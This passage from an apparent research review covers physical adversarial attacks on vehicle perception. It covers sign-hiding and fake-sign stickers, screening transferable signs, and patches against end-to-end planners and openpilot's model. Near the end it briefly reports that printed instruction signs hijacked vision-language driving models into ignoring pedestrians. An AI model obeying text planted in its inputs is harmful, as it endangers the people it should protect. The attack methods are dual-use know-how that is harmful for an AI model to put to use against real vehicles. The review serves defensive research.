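Independence is a strong assumption. A sticker that fools the detector at 20 metres is more likely than average to fool it at 15, because the pattern, the light and the model are the same. In the extreme case, an attack with a 50% success rate works either in all five stretches or in none. SysHA would then be 50% instead of 3.1%, and SysAA 50% instead of 96.9%.

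The results from the cars look closer to this extreme, since each attack worked in every run or in none. Multiplying the rates may therefore make hiding attacks seem weaker than they are. A team with access to the vehicle can avoid this by counting complete drives in which the car never registered the sign.

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking (7 m/s²), so a stop sign first read at 5 metres is effectively hidden. For stop signs, the product should include only the stretches where the car still has room to stop. A false sign can also appear too late to matter, as the older false stop signs did in Ma and colleagues' simulator.

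### What memory changes for a defender

When the system remembers signs it has read, one correct reading defeats a hiding attack, but one false reading can be enough for an appearing attack to succeed. The detector therefore needs to be much more robust against appearing attacks. To keep each attack's success rate below 10% over five independent stretches, the detector can miss a real sign up to 63% of the time in each stretch, but it can report a false one only 2.1% of the time.

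Improving the detector also reduces hiding attacks more than appearing attacks. Suppose adversarial training lowers an attack's success rate in each stretch from 57% to 30%. A hiding attack would then succeed on 0.2% of drives instead of 6%, and an appearing attack on 83% instead of 98%. A manufacturer whose system has memory should therefore put more effort into rejecting false signs, for example by training on roadside objects that aren't signs.

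The car's memory also weakens the case for an ensemble that keeps every member's detections, because memory already gives much of the same protection against hiding attacks. The false signs such an ensemble lets in would also stay in memory.

A system can reduce the imbalance by requiring several readings before it stores a sign. The next table applies this idea to an attack that works half the time in each of five independent stretches:

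| Stretches in which the car must read the sign | Hiding attack succeeds (%) | Appearing attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 81.3 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 3.1 |

No setting works well against both attacks, so memory can't replace a more robust detector. Designers could still choose different settings for different signs. For instance, a highway speed limit of 5 km/h might need more confirmation than one of 100 km/h.

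These recommendations come from arithmetic rather than from tests in cars. Wang and colleagues left the evaluation of defences to future work.

### How far the low success rate reassures

The results for individual cars don't fit the idea that memory explains the low average. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and both successful attacks fooled a car that has memory. Memory could still account for the average taken alone, because an attack that works 51.6% of the time in each of four stretches would hide the sign in all four on 7.1% of drives, close to the 6.67% that the researchers observed.

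Poor transfer is at least as likely a cause. The attacker had only two surrogates, and the cars' detectors may differ greatly from both. If so, the protection could disappear when someone finds a better surrogate. The researchers couldn't separate the two causes because they could see only what each car displayed.

The test conditions also limit what the result shows:

- The cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h). At 25 mph, they would have had only a fifth as many frames in which to read the sign correctly.
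- The tests took place on sunny afternoons, so they don't cover night, rain or low sun.
- The attacks were older ones, each computed on a single surrogate. Xue (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, instead optimises a patch on several detectors at once and adjusts how much each one contributes. In digital and physical tests, this patch transferred better than earlier attacks.
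- Nobody outside the manufacturers knows what defences the cars contain. A car that resisted the attacks may use adversarial training, an ensemble, an input filter or none of these.

Some commercial systems in the study resisted some attacks, but the study provides no evidence that any particular defence was responsible.

### An attacker who selects the signs

A test from 2019 shows how much more an attacker can achieve by screening many candidates. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, engineers at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, attacked the sign recognition of one production car. They had no access to its model and saw only its final output. They expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer, so they tried to find the promising ones before printing any:

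1. They trained two classifiers on German speed limit signs and computed perturbations on them. The perturbations used only shades of grey, so they could pass for wear or sun damage.
2. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres at various angles.
3. A separate classifier, standing in for the car's, labelled the photographs. The engineers kept about 100 signs that fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it read the original correctly.
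4. They chose a smaller set by hand, printed the signs at full size and placed them around a test track among unaltered ones.

The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours of the day. About 40% of the printed signs fooled it, and these worked on almost every lap. Wang and colleagues later found the same all-or-nothing pattern.

The engineers counted an attack as a success if the car reported the speed limit they had chosen or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. They couldn't explain the freezes, which are a loss of availability rather than a misreading. They counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, because they considered that a valid response to an altered sign. The 40% success rate therefore understates the problem for a defender worried about missed speed limits.

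The 40% applies to signs screened for having already fooled another classifier, so it doesn't measure how often an unselected sign would work. But a real attacker can screen signs in the same way, and needs only one that works. Wang and colleagues tried just six versions of the attack on each function, which may partly explain their low rate.

The 2019 attack also had a different aim, making the car read one speed limit as another. McAfee's strip of tape did the same, as *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported at the time. Memory offers less protection against this kind of error. If the car reads the wrong number throughout the approach, it stores the wrong number. If the readings conflict, the result depends on which one the software uses, and neither SysHA nor SysAA covers that case.

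The engineers tested one car, which they didn't name, and its software is now at least seven years old. Their result shows that a transfer attack on a production system was possible at ordinary driving speeds, but not how many current cars are vulnerable.

### False signs on two recent cars

The best recent evidence on appearing attacks comes from Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study by Wang and colleagues. They made pictures with an image generator, printed them and drove two cars from leading brands past them. One car didn't recognise stop signs, so they mainly tested a false 5 km/h speed limit. On another car they tried a false "children crossing" warning.

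Ma and colleagues placed the pictures directly in front of the car or to one side, and repeated each scenario ten times on a sunny afternoon. A person in the back seat watched the displays and counted a success whenever the false sign appeared. The overall success rate was 97%. The researchers had no access to either car's software.

| Study | Aim of the attack | Cars | Speed | Repetitions | Success |
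|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | Change a speed limit | 1 | 30–70 km/h | Several laps | About 40% of printed signs |
| Wang and colleagues | Hide a stop sign or speed limit | 4 | 8 km/h | 3 per combination | 6.67% overall |
| Ma and colleagues | Invent a speed limit or warning | 2 | Not reported | 10 per scenario | 97% overall |

The contrast between 6.67% and 97% fits the prediction that memory helps appearing attacks and hinders hiding attacks. But it doesn't measure the effect of memory, because the two studies used different cars, signs and generations of attack. Running both kinds of attack on the same cars would be a much better test.

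Ma and colleagues also recorded only what the cars displayed, so the road tests don't show whether either car would have braked for the false speed limit. That depends on whether the car's speed control uses the recognised sign, and on what checks come between recognition and speed control.

### Driving models without a separate sign recogniser

Some newer systems use an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that turns camera images directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Such a model may never produce a separate "stop sign" label that the system could store or display, so a tester has to judge an attack by what the vehicle does.

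Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three complete driving systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the simulator CARLA. The systems came from a public research competition and used ordinary camera images without lidar. The attacker placed a visible patch in the scene and had full access to each neural network but not to the software around it.

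Patches designed to stop the vehicle worked on all three systems. Against TCP, the patch succeeded in all three runs, while a patch of random noise and one made without accounting for the simulator's lighting failed to stop the vehicle. Patches designed to steer the vehicle off course changed the path that the network predicted, but the vehicle stayed in its lane.

The surrounding software explains the difference. If TCP's predicted path points too far from the next GPS waypoint, a fixed rule steers towards the waypoint instead. With this rule switched off, the patch made the vehicle leave its lane. NEAT resisted the patch even without its rules, probably because its controller smoothed out the false command. Wong and colleagues calculated that GPS rules alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

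These rules protected against steering attacks because GPS provided an independent check on direction. The systems had no comparable check on whether to stop. Defenders of an end-to-end system should therefore list the independent checks on each action and focus testing on the actions that have none. The evidence is narrow because it comes from two locations and from systems published in 2021 and 2022.

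### Attacks on a driver-assistance product

In a second study, *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked Supercombo, the end-to-end model in openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai that people can install in their own cars. Supercombo uses camera images to find lane lines, estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead and plan the car's movements.

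The researchers perturbed the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded videos and measured the average error in the model's estimate of its distance. The next table shows this error for two distance ranges. A positive error means the model placed the vehicle too far away, which could make a car brake too late.

| Attack | Error at 0–20 m, ordinary model | Error at 0–20 m, adversarially trained | Error at 60–80 m, ordinary model | Error at 60–80 m, adversarially trained |
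|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.14 m | −43.04 m |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 4.17 m | 4.65 m | 0.16 m |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 5.84 m | 8.49 m | 1.47 m |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 m | 4.89 m | 6.83 m | 0.79 m |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and CAP-Attack updates its perturbation from frame to frame. The trained model learned from a mixture of all four kinds of altered image. Its errors at close range were much smaller, though an error of almost 6 metres is still dangerous when the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away.

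Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training made the model less accurate at long range, based on one figure, an error of −43 metres under random noise. If that figure is correct, the model would place a vehicle 70 metres away at about 27 metres and might brake for no reason. But long-range errors decreased under the other three attacks, so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. Averages can also hide large errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

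The improvement may be overstated. The researchers drew their training and test images from the same stored sets of attacked images and don't describe computing new attacks on the retrained model, so the results probably show resistance to replayed attacks. Recorded video also can't show how errors build up once the car's braking changes what the camera sees.

Two filters reduced the close-range error under Auto-PGD about as much as training did. Random resizing and padding lowered it to 5.04 metres but produced errors of more than 20 metres at long range. A diffusion model, which reconstructs a clean version of the image, lowered it to 4.98 metres but took one to two seconds per image, which is far too slow for driving.

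### Other evidence on end-to-end models

Several studies from 2026 suggest that newer planners are vulnerable too. *Off the Rails* (2026) added simulated patches to recorded driving scenes and tested four planners that generate possible paths and choose among them. In one recorded drive, the patch succeeded against all four. Across all the drives, one of the planners, DiffusionDrive, came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases with the patch, up from 4.9% without it.

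In the same study, a control patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against one planner, but collision rates didn't change. The success measure had counted an effect that made no difference to safety. Tests of end-to-end models should therefore report collisions, lane departures and unnecessary stops alongside any overall success rate.

An attack on an end-to-end model may not need to work continuously. *AD²* (2026) studied attackers who disturb the camera's signal with sound or electromagnetic waves, again in CARLA. Disturbing only some frames made the vehicles drive much worse. A sign recogniser with memory could ignore disturbed frames once it had read a sign, but a planner has to keep responding to new images. The study also presents a detector for these attacks, but the researchers tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it.

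*UniAda* (2026) describes a method that finds a single faint perturbation that disturbs both steering and acceleration across many images, and tests the method on three end-to-end driving systems. Because the perturbation covers the image rather than an object, an attacker would need a way to alter the camera's data.

Models that combine vision with language have a further weakness because they can read instructions in the scene. UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports that its researchers misled such models with printed signs, including in tests on a small robotic car in good and bad lighting. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the signs made one driving system ignore pedestrians in 81.8% of cases. Because the attack uses legible text rather than a faint pattern, training on small pixel changes is unlikely to stop it.

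None of these studies attacked an end-to-end model while it was driving a full-size commercial car. Platforms such as *MetAdv* (2025), which links a simulator to a physical vehicle, could help researchers see how the vehicle responds to such an attack without putting other road users at risk.
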